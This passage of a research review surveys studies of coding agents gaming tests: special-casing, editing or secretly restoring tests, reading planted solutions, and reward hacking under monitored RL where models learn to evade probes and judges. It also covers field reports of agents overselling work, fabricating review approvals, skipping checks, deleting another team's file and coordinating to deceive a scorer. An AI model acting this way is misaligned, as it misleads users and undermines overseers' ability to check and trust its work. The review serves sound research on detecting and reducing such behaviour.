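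By one measure, the gaming that remained was harder to detect. Ghosh used fixed rules to check for signs such as edited tests or test inputs copied into the program. For Sonnet and the smaller Haiku 5.5 together, the rules missed 15 of 41 gamed programs without a notice about an AI reviewer and 8 of 9 with it. These figures come from 150 and 120 runs, respectively, on tasks with an altered answer, so the rate of missed gaming went from 10% of runs to about 7%. Missed gaming therefore made up a larger share of all gaming without becoming more frequent, as in Gomez's results on test edits.

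A model judge caught all 55 gamed programs from the baseline and AI-reviewer conditions across three Claude models, while the fixed rules caught 27. The judge and the rules each flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. The rules missed special cases that didn't contain the test's exact values, such as a program that returned 0 whenever a certain input was 0. The judge was itself Sonnet 5.5, which could have led to shared errors, but these special cases were all fairly obvious. In *ImpossibleBench*, model judges did much worse on larger programs.

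The judge also caught all 55 when it saw only the agent's final report. Ghosh had asked each agent to tell the user what it had changed and why, and anything else the user should know. Every agent that had gamed the tests mentioned the special case. Without that request, Sonnet mentioned it in none of 47 cases, Opus 5.5 in none of 5, and Haiku in 2 of 3. Asking for a report takes much less compute than another review, but it depends on the agent being candid. The agents that Smyth and colleagues studied often claimed to have read files they had skipped.

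In three runs, Sonnet changed a test so that it would pass, ran it, and then restored the original. The change appeared only in the log of its actions, so a verifier that compares the test files before and after the run would miss it.

Sonnet usually gamed the tests early. In 16 of the 55 cases, the agent wrote the special case before running any tests, and the median case came on its fourth turn. Gaming was no more likely after a long series of failures. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, GPT-5.5 rarely copied an exploit until an honest attempt had failed. In Ghosh's tasks, the agent could read the tests and see the contradiction from the start, so a warning issued only after a rejection would often have come too late.

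A short instruction against gaming doesn't always reduce every form of it. In another condition of Gomez's experiment, agents received such an instruction without the written policy or the reporting tool. Gamed runs fell from 85 to 61 out of 360, but runs with edited tests rose from 35 to 44. Gaming without test edits, nearly all of it special-casing, therefore fell from 50 runs to 17.

This fits a shift from special-casing to test editing, although an increase of nine runs could be due to chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for all of the increase, as its runs with edits rose from 5 to 16 out of 45. The submitted program was correct in all 16, so the agent may have been repairing a faulty test to get a correct program accepted. The written policy explicitly prohibited editing the tests, and with that policy alone the number of runs with edits fell to 23, but Gemini 3.5 Flash still edited tests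 in 9 runs, more than with no instruction.

### Warnings about exploits they do not name

Developers can't warn agents about a specific exploit they haven't discovered, so Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested whether a general warning helps. They added a folder called "admin", containing the reference solution and the tests, to each of 89 command-line tasks. Software recorded any access to these files, so the researchers didn't need a judge to decide whether an agent had used them.

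Five models attempted the tasks without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. The first warning said that the environment might contain a vulnerability and that the agent should avoid it. The second mentioned an information leak. The third told the agent not to access files with solutions or tests, and the fourth told it not to read the folder. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the files.

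| Model | No warning | Possible vulnerability | Possible leak | No solution or test files | Do not read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the models, the vaguest warning cut the rate roughly in half, and mentioning a leak brought it below 6%. So a warning can help against an exploit it doesn't name, although much less than a specific warning does. Gemini's rate rose after the vaguest warning. This could be chance, but there is no sign that the warning helped. In one run, Gemini considered whether copying the reference solution would count as exploiting a vulnerability and decided it was legitimate problem-solving.

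The rates for unwarned agents are hard to interpret, because reading a file in the working folder isn't obviously cheating. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the note they reproduce only explains what the files are for.

Some agents also found ways around the wording of a warning. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but it ran the solution and test scripts, reasoning that running them was different from reading them. After being warned about a leak, Claude Opus 5 looked up the reference solution's method for cracking a password and treated this as separate from looking up the answer.

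The study can't show whether gaming moved elsewhere, because the software monitored only the planted files. An agent that followed the warning but exploited another weakness would count as honest. Researchers could test this better by planting two exploits, warning agents about one, and counting how often they use the other.

### Why the trends by model strength disagree

Stronger models generally gamed more in *ImpossibleBench*, while weaker ones had larger visible-to-held-out gaps in *SpecBench*. The newer studies don't settle the matter:

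| Study | What counted as gaming | Comparison between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | Passing a test that contradicts the task | Sonnet 5.5, the middle of three Claude models, gamed 43% of tasks with an altered answer; the stronger Opus gamed 6% and the weaker Haiku 3% |
| Gomez | Special-casing or editing tests on faulty problems | Kimi K2.7 solved the fewest problems and gamed least (9%); Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 solved about equally many but gamed 38% and 11% |
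| Gui | Searching for a hidden answer | On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash searched on six and the full GLM-5.3 on four; Kimi K3 searched on four and the older Kimi K2.7 on one |
| Roth and colleagues | Accessing a planted solution or tests | GLM-5.2 gamed about twice as often as Kimi K3 without a warning |

One reason for the disagreement is that greater ability can push the rate in either direction. Suppose a model games only tasks that it can't solve honestly. Then

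$$\text{share of tasks gamed} = u \times t \times s$$

where $u$ is the share of tasks it can't solve, $t$ is the share of those on which it tries to game the tests, and $s$ is the share of these attempts that succeed. A stronger model has a lower $u$ on ordinary tasks but probably a higher $s$.

Suppose a weak and a strong model are equally willing to game, with $t = 0.5$. The weak model can't solve 60% of ordinary tasks ($u = 0.6$), and 40% of its attempts at gaming succeed. The strong model can't solve 20% ($u = 0.2$), and 90% of its attempts succeed. The weak model therefore games 12% of ordinary tasks and the strong one 9%. On impossible tasks, $u = 1$ for both, so the weak model games 20% and the strong one 45%. The order reverses even though both models are equally willing to game.

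The measures also capture different things. The gap in *SpecBench* includes unintentional errors, which weaker models make more often. Accessing a planted solution takes little skill, so that rate depends more on whether the model treats this as acceptable. Differences in how companies train their models can also matter more than capability. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.5 left library components unused or missing in five of six runs with access to the tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in two of six.

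Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on other benchmarks and found that gaming rates depended heavily on the form of gaming. All four gamed 78% to 100% of the tasks from *ImpossibleBench* but at most 2% of those from *EvilGenie*. Of the four, GLM-5.2 gamed the most when it could open a planted solution and the least on the impossible tasks.

Gaming rates depend on the choice of problems, even within one benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol gamed at most 2% of the *EvilGenie* tasks in Roth and colleagues' experiment. Gomez tested the model on only the nine faulty problems from that benchmark, and it gamed 13% of its runs.

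## Training studies in which the checker sets the reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many programs, a verifier scores them, and training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the verifier accepts a wrong program during training, the model learns to write more programs of that kind, whereas the same error at release lets through only that one program.

Suppose a model's honest programs pass the tests half the time, while programs that game the tests always pass. At the start, 2% of its programs game the tests crudely, such as with lookup tables, and 0.1% do so subtly. Suppose also that each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of program in proportion to how often it earns the reward. Gaming then doubles relative to honest work in every round. Now suppose a reviewer withholds the reward from 90% of the crude programs but from none of the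 subtle ones.

| Rounds of training | No reviewer: crude, subtle | With reviewer: crude, subtle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2%, 0.1% | 2%, 0.1% |
| 5 | 39%, 2% | 0%, 3% |
| 10 | 91%, 5% | 0%, 51% |
| 15 | 95%, 5% | 0%, 97% |

The reviewer almost eliminates crude gaming within five rounds. But after ten rounds, half of all programs contain subtle gaming, compared with 5% without the reviewer. Subtle gaming increases because crude gaming no longer crowds it out, which is displacement rather than selection. After ten rounds, total gaming is still much lower with the reviewer than without it, but after fifteen it is not much lower.

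In real training, legitimate solutions also improve, which reduces the advantage of gaming. Training also can't reinforce a trick that the model never produces.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), an early study of this problem that used human checkers, found that training on human feedback could make a model's wrong programs more convincing to human reviewers.

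### The Qwen Team's task filter and behaviour monitor

*The Verification Horizon* describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team checks both the training tasks and the agent's behaviour. The team builds the tasks from developers' changes to public software. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix, but they may still not match the task description. One description was just "do-while loop", but the tests also required an unrelated operator. Another task was to fix an import that failed when an optional package was missing, but its tests checked unrelated physics calculations.

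The team finds such tasks with a quality judge, an agent that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests to decide whether the description is clear and whether the tests match it. The team compared the judge's verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and is 100% for a perfect judge. On whether the tests matched the description, a majority of three votes scored 75.0% and a majority of five scored 78.4%. Keeping three votes but showing the judge worked examples and the official fix raised the score to 81.2%, so better information helped more than extra votes, though it slightly lowered the score on clarity.

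Faulty tasks were especially common among those the model never solved. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two SWE-bench variants and made little difference on a third.

An agent can take shortcuts even on good tasks. An automated review of training runs by Qwen-Turbo, an internal model, looked for seven suspect behaviours. Overall, 60.0% of runs passed their tests.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
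|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's local history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing the final code by reasoning about the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the test software or its settings | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up information about the fix online | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing tests or expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |

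Only the two behaviours that bring in an outside solution were associated with above-average success. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories, which may be why searching them didn't help. Tampering had low pass rates but may still have helped, since agents may tamper mainly on tasks they can't otherwise solve. Finding out which behaviours training would reinforce requires comparing runs on the same task.

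The categories are also broad. In the example of changing tests, the agent created a separate test file to reproduce a bug, which many developers would consider good practice.

The team then trained Qwen-Turbo with a behaviour monitor that reads the whole run, including commands, network access, edits and the final code. During training, the team penalised any run that matched a pattern on the monitor's list, such as opening the original fix. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent inspected new runs and added recurring shortcuts to the list. It prioritised runs that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor.

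These are the averages across three SWE-bench variants. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed and triggered it ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without triggering it ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All runs that passed | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The first row shows that the model rarely tried the listed shortcuts after training, which is evidence of removal rather than detection, at least for those shortcuts. The overall pass rate fell by almost 8 points, which on its own would suggest that the monitor had made the model worse.

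However, the same monitor set the penalties and labelled the runs, so any gaming it missed counts as clean. The patterns the team names mostly involve looking up an existing fix. An agent that recalls the fix from memory would leave no trace of a lookup, and Ludwig and colleagues found that recall became more common when agents lost network access. Some of the 20-point rise in clean solutions could have come from recall.

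Hidden gaming would have to increase greatly to cancel out the improvement. If the unmonitored model had none, total gaming would be unchanged only if 28 of the monitored model's 60.5 percentage points of solutions that looked clean, nearly half, were gamed. That seems unlikely, but a smaller increase would be easy to miss. Human reviewers could check for one by labelling clean-looking solutions from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

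### A test function that the model can overwrite

Researchers can more easily measure what a monitor misses when they know exactly how the model can cheat. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, created a coding task with one deliberate loophole. The evaluator calls a function, run_tests, which the model can replace with its own version. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed.

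They repeated each experiment ten times with the training data in a different order. A run counted as reward hacking if gamed programs outnumbered correct ones or if the model largely stopped writing correct programs. Without a monitor, all ten runs counted as reward hacking.

The researchers then penalised programs flagged by one of two monitors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a judge, the larger model Qwen3 235B. With either monitor, the model still learned to cheat in most runs. The models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

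Simulated monitors did as well or better, even when they were no more accurate before training. These monitors knew the right answer but gave the wrong one at random, 10% or 30% of the time. An example with the 10% error rate and a 3-point penalty shows why the kind of error matters. A program that cheats earns 3.5 points if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it, for an average of

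$$0.1 \times 3.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

An honest program that passes 35% of the time, and that the monitor wrongly penalises 10% of the time, earns on average

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

Honesty earns more reward, and the model can't make the monitor miss its cheating more often. But if a real judge always misses one style of cheating, that style earns 3.5 points every time, however accurate the judge is on average. In training, consistently missing one style of cheating can therefore do more harm than a higher rate of random errors.

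Both real monitors became less reliable as the model adapted to them. The model first exploited cases that the probe already missed, and later its internal activations also changed in ways that made the probe miss more. The judge also missed hacks more often as training went on. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a model strongly optimised against a monitor of its reasoning still gamed the task in ways the monitor no longer detected. Models can also conceal exploits without such pressure. Many of the models trained by Hu and colleagues left exploits out of their written reasoning even though the reward did not favour this.

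Replacing the judge after training would have recovered little of the lost accuracy. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other models not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. The four judges seem to have shared many weaknesses, though they also used the same prompt, which may partly explain the similar drops.

Choosing a more capable judge from the start helped more. All four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less of that accuracy during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Giving the judge more compute to reason before each verdict improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM's.

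Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which drops flagged programs from training instead of penalising them. Screening removes the reward for hacks that a monitor catches but leaves the full reward for those it misses. With the probe, screening stopped the change in the model's activations, but some runs still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, screening had no benefit.

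Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also encouraged the model to adapt more to the probe. When the penalty rose with the monitor's score and had double weight, the model ended up writing only wrong programs in 40% of runs.

Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. When the untrained model could solve 49% of the problems instead of 20%, only 60% of the runs learned to cheat, and they did so later. This fits the example at the start of the section, where gaming spreads because it earns more reward than honest work. Training on problems the model can sometimes solve may therefore provide some of the benefit of a better verifier.

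### Strong penalties and a second monitor

A strong penalty worked much better in Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3-8B on contest problems, in a coding environment with prompts designed to elicit cheating. The reward was

$$\text{reward} = R - \lambda\psi$$

where $R$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is a monitor's suspicion score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The monitor reads the activations that the model produces as it writes the code.

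Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing programs cheated. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, 1% to 5% did. Cheating programs that passed also fell as a share of all attempts, in one setting from about 47% to 0.5%, calculated from the reported rates. The overall pass rate fell from about 56% to 31%, so here too a less useful model would have looked better on the visible tests.

Weak penalties reduced cheating far less. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a program that passes by cheating still gets half a point even if the monitor gives it the maximum cheating score, while one that fails without cheating gets nothing. After 120 training steps, 81% of passing programs still cheated, about the same as with no penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, 30% cheated.

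GPT-5.4 labelled the passing programs, whereas the Qwen Team's experiment relied on the monitor's own labels. But GPT-5.4 and the monitor weren't fully independent, because Jiang and colleagues had trained the monitor on GPT-5.4's labels. They also ran hidden tests. Under the strong penalty, 27% to 32% of attempts were labelled honest and passed the visible tests, but only 16% to 17% also passed the hidden tests. More than a third of the programs labelled honest were therefore wrong. Many of these failures are probably ordinary mistakes, but they would also include any gaming that GPT-5.4 missed. Even so, correct programs were far more common than without the penalty, when they made up 3% to 6% of attempts.

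In another of their experiments, the gaming clearly changed form. They replaced the activation monitor with a detector that uses only the words in the text. At first the detector separated cheating programs from honest ones well, but by step 240 it usually rated the cheating programs as less suspicious than the honest ones. Cheating was back to 46% of the passing programs in training. The activation monitor, which did not affect the reward in this experiment, still flagged 96% of the cheating programs. A second monitor that doesn't affect the reward can therefore show when the first has stopped working, provided the two have different weaknesses.

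The activation monitor may have held up here, while the probe used by Wong and colleagues did not, for several reasons. Jiang and colleagues trained their monitor on about 133,000 labelled runs by the same model in the same environment. Wong and colleagues trained their basic probe on other kinds of data. When they built a probe from three cheating runs in the same environment, it suppressed cheating, but in new runs the model's activations still changed in ways that made its readings misleading.

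The amount of training differed too. Jiang and colleagues' main comparison ran for 120 steps with eight attempts per step, or 960 attempts. Wong and colleagues used 256 programs per step for 400 steps, or about 102,000 programs. The activation monitor still worked when the strongly penalised runs continued to 360 steps, but that is only 2,880 attempts. It's not clear that the monitor would still work after a hundred times as much optimisation.

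### Whether the verifier has to improve with the generator

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as models become more capable, so the verifier has to evolve along with the generator. Two of its results support part of this claim. In the training run without the behaviour monitor, the test pass rate stayed high while clean solutions fell sharply late in training. In web design, judges that read a page's code and looked at screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and models learned to write increasingly long code. Both fixed rewards became less useful under optimisation, much as best-of-N selection can get worse when a larger search finds programs that the scorer overrates.

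These results don't establish that every fixed reward will fail. In web design, a better judge solved the problem while staying fixed. It operated the page in a browser and produced higher test scores without the growth in length.

The behaviour monitor's list grew during training, but the reported comparison is with no monitor, so it can't show whether updating the list mattered. The result therefore illustrates the claim more than it supports it. A better experiment would train one model against the original list and another against the updated one, then have a separate judge label the gaming in both.

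The team's evaluator for whole software projects is also mainly an illustration. This agent sometimes repaired a project before scoring it, ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or made excuses for failures. With revised instructions, it picked the best of up to four versions 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%, but even more detailed instructions lowered the rate to 59.6%. Because the set of projects was fixed, the team was correcting the evaluator's own errors, not responding to a generator that had learned to exploit them.

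The paper also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide every non-trivial question about what programs do. This rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but it doesn't mean a model will learn to exploit a particular checker.

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly by training a critic against the generator. The generator writes a program, and the critic reads it and proposes an input that might make it fail. A validator runs both the program and a reference solution on that input. The critic earns the reward if the outputs differ; otherwise the generator does. The critic therefore has to keep finding new weaknesses as the generator fixes old ones.

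The table shows average success rates on five sets of coding benchmarks for two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of them already trained to follow instructions.

| Reward used in training | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.8% | 55.1% |
| Fixed learned scorer | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Fixed tests | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| Critic trained with the generator | 53.2% | 56.6% |

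The trained critic did best, but it beat fixed tests by less than a percentage point. It needed 2,000 problems, 9% as many as the other methods used, and 192,000 test runs, compared with 7.86 million for the fixed tests. These counts leave out the compute needed to train the critic and write its tests, which is probably more than short programs take to run.

Wu and colleagues also trained a generator against a frozen copy of the critic to check whether the critic had to keep learning. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. They conclude that the generator had learned to exploit the frozen critic's habits. But the share would also fall if the generator made fewer errors. Running both critics on the same programs would distinguish these explanations.

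The generator reached 93.3% on HumanEval with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one. This difference of two exercises only weakly favours a critic that keeps learning.

In the same comparison on short biographies, a model trained against a frozen critic was about as accurate as one trained against a learning critic, but its biographies contained fewer correct facts (17.8 compared with 21.6). It had improved its accuracy partly by making fewer claims, which shows how a generator can satisfy a frozen critic without doing better work.

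Training the critic doesn't remove errors in the validator. Wu and colleagues took their reference solutions for code from the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was also one of the two generators, and kept those that passed the original tests. If the reference and the generator both treated 1900 as a leap year, a critic that proposed 1900 would lose, and training would reinforce the mistake. Using reference solutions from GPT-4o gave almost the same average score (56.5%), so errors shared within the Qwen family probably weren't a major problem. Wu and colleagues didn't count gamed programs, so their code results measure correctness and not whether gaming changed form.

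A verifier may not need retraining every time the generator improves. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained verifiers to pick the one correct program from a set of two to five without running any of them. The training programs came from weak models. On programs from stronger models, accuracy fell by only 4.85% on average. It fell by 14.2% when the wrong programs came from weak models but were closer to correct, passing 70% to 90% of their tests.

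This is consistent with the earlier finding that stronger models' errors are harder to detect, because Venkatkrishna and colleagues deliberately kept the comparisons easy when they switched to stronger models. The only wrong programs they used passed at most half of their tests. In practice, stronger models probably write more of the nearly correct programs that the verifiers found difficult. The generators also hadn't trained against these verifiers, so the small drop is weak evidence of how well the verifiers would work if they set the reward.

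## Observations of coding agents in real use

Most of the experiments so far gave agents a deliberate weakness to exploit, such as a faulty test or a planted solution. Records of ordinary coding sessions show what agents do without one. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, covers about 8,600 such sessions. Some come from SWE-chat, a public dataset of developers' sessions with coding agents, and the rest from Transluce's own use of agents.

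### False reports and evaded reviews

Transluce looked for two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when its messages make its work look better or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports, when it could easily have given an accurate report. For example, it might say that the tests pass without having run them. An agent evades monitoring when it weakens a test or review process without the user's permission, for instance by disabling a test. Transluce counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production.

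| | Public SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The headline rate of about 2% for each severe behaviour applies only to the SWE-chat sessions. Pooling the two sources gives about 1.1%. More than three-quarters of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, so the figures mostly reflect one model that is no longer current.

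Neither behaviour is quite the same as specification gaming. An agent that fails without cheating and then reports success has overstated its work, but it has not gamed a test. An agent games the check when it disables a failing test to get its code accepted.

In some severe cases, the agent said that a review had passed before it was complete, or made up a person's approval. Other agents wrote log entries that only independent agents were supposed to write. In such a session, the developer gets a record of a review that had not been completed, much as agents in OverclaimBench claimed to have read files they had skipped. Adding reviewers wouldn't help if the coding agent can report their verdicts for them. It would be safer for the reviewer to record its own verdict somewhere the coding agent can't write.

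Agents often justified skipping a check by reasoning that the change was small or that the full process was excessive. Some skipped checks despite explicit instructions to follow the full process.

An agent can only evade a check that exists, and many coding sessions involve no review. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules. Without that user's 41 cases, the SWE-chat rate would be about 1.1%. A team that adds a review rule may therefore record more evasion even if its agents are no more inclined to evade checks, so a count of evasions alone can't show whether a rise is displacement.

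### How Transluce labelled the sessions

Claude Opus 5 judged each session against written rules. Another Claude model had drafted the rules from descriptions and annotated examples, and the researchers revised them by hand. They tried the rules on 100 random sessions, read cases labelled severe, and compared the results with a small set of human-labelled sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued as strongly as it could against each severe label and decided whether to overturn it.

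This procedure guards well against false positives. But the second model was given only cases that the first had flagged as severe, so it could not find any that the first had missed.

Transluce also found omissions harder to detect than false statements. If an agent says that a change is ready to merge but never launched the required reviewers, the judge has to search the whole session to confirm that the launch is missing. The method is therefore weakest on this subtler misreporting, which matters most if stronger checks push agents away from open cheating.

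Other cases were ambiguous even after a close reading. Agents frequently skipped tests, saying the failures were old or unrelated, and seldom checked whether this was true. Without the full codebase, the researchers often couldn't tell either. Some users also seemed content for the agent to skip the usual process.

User complaints are weaker evidence. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, from sources such as GitHub and Hacker News. A model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many sessions they come from, so they can't show how often agents misbehave. They also include only what users noticed, so complaints could fall if gaming became harder to see, even if the amount of gaming stayed the same.

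### Patches that maintainers would refuse

The maintainers of a software project can often see problems that its tests miss. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents. They said whether they would merge each patch or request changes, and gave their main reason for any request.

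Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests. On average, the share of patches they would merge was 24 percentage points below the test score. According to LeadDev, maintainers refused between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model.

METR found that maintainers would refuse about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for the fact that maintainers don't always agree about good code. To make this adjustment, METR had them review human-written patches as a baseline, then divided the merge rate for AI patches by the merge rate for human ones. For example, if maintainers would merge 80% of the human patches and 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, the adjusted merge rate would be 50%.

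The maintainers refused patches that failed at their main function, broke other code, or were of poor quality. A patch refused for poor quality may work perfectly but be hard to read or maintain, so the share of patches they refused, one half, is not an estimate of how much test-passing code is wrong.

A rough comparison suggests that quality may account for many of the maintainers' refusals. Yu and colleagues' extra tests rejected 15% to 20% of passing patches on the same benchmark. If a similar share of METR's patches behaved wrongly, 60% to 70% of the refusals would be about quality rather than wrong behavior. But the agents and the mix of projects differed, and maintainers may notice faults that generated tests miss.

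Few of the refused patches are likely to be gamed, since agents working on SWE-bench normally can't see the tests. The study is mainly evidence that passing the tests leaves a lot about a patch unchecked.

The result may also understate what agents can do when a reviewer is involved. Human contributors usually get comments and a chance to revise, but these agents got neither. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may write better patches. METR found signs that the maintainers' ratings were improving more slowly than test scores, though it considers this finding weaker.

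### Cheating rates for current models

Newer models seem to cheat less on at least one independent test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cawley (2026) covered the results for TechRadar in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, under the question "The end of reward hacking?"

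Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Each model attempts every scenario five times, and its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
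| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Each model had 125 runs, five for each of 25 scenarios, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score corresponds to about one run with cheating and Claude Opus 5.5's to about five. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance.

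Gray Swan also counts crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected as cheating, not just gaming a test suite. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a low rate of special-casing or test editing.

The scores alone don't show whether a model cheats less or cheats in ways that are harder to detect. If Claude Opus 5.5 really cheats as often as Claude Opus 5, the benchmark must have missed about 71% of Opus 5.5's cheating, even if it caught every case from Opus 5. A real decline seems more likely, though a modest shift towards hidden cheating could easily go unnoticed. There are only about 125 runs per model, so people could check by reading every run that counted as clean.

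Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The test compares models rather than amounts of checking, so it can't show whether verification caused the lower rates. Developers may have changed their training in many other ways.

A model's rate of apparent gaming can also change with the wording of a task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never mentioned this in its final message. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. Hoang argues that the original wording could honestly be read as allowing tools.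 On that reading, using the engine wasn't cheating, though failing to disclose it would still be a problem for the user.

The rates reported for Claude Opus 4.6 depend heavily on the setting. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that the model tried to game about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, where it used elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric. Transluce's judge found monitor evasion of any severity in 16% of the model's SWE-chat sessions. The figures measure different behaviour, and ordinary development projects rarely have a hidden grading rubric to steal.

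MIRI also describes a case that resembles displacement. When the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. The example doesn't show how often agents do this or how often it works.

According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 exchanged messages about how to deceive its automatic scorer. This is a single case, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents do this.

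### Why usage data can't isolate the effect of checking

In all of these observations, teams chose how much to check instead of having the amount assigned at random, and they probably check more when the code is important or has caused trouble before. A heavily reviewed project might therefore contain more gaming than a lightly reviewed one even if the reviews work well. Comparing the same team before and after it adds a reviewer can also mislead, because the team may change models or start harder work in the meantime.

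Most of the labels also come from models, which can miss cheating in long sessions. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a benchmark that Meta released in October 2026 to measure how well models detect such cheating. It contains 169 records of research agents. The cheating occurred naturally in 41 of them, and researchers inserted it in the other 128. A record has 264 commands on average, and the judge has to identify the exact command that is the cheat, typically just one per record.

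Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 score of 64.9%, and most of the other models scored below 53%. Opus 5 also labelled Transluce's sessions, and it may have done better there because deciding whether a session contains misbehaviour is easier than finding the exact command. Model judges did well on the clear cases that Gabor and colleagues studied, so long records and unclear behaviour are probably what make detection difficult. Human labels can be wrong too, since people can be unreliable at spotting gaming, as Roth and colleagues point out.

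A judge that catches crude gaming more often than subtle gaming can make a change of form look like an improvement. Suppose it catches 90% of crude cases and 20% of subtle ones, and a company strengthens its tests between two batches of 10,000 sessions:

| | Crude cases | Subtle cases | All cases | Cases the judge finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 100 | 500 | 380 |
| After | 100 | 300 | 400 | 150 |

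The recorded rate of gaming falls 61%, from 3.8% to 1.5%, while actual gaming falls by only 20% and subtle gaming triples. The company would see this as a success, even though gaming had shifted substantially to subtler forms.

A second judge can help estimate how many cases the first one missed. If one judge finds 60 cases, another finds 50, and 30 of those are the same, then the first judge found 60% of the second judge's cases. If it finds the same share of all cases, there are about 100 in total, and the two judges together missed about 20. But this works only if their errors are independent. If the judges tend to miss the same cases, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Cases that neither judge can detect don't affect the estimate.

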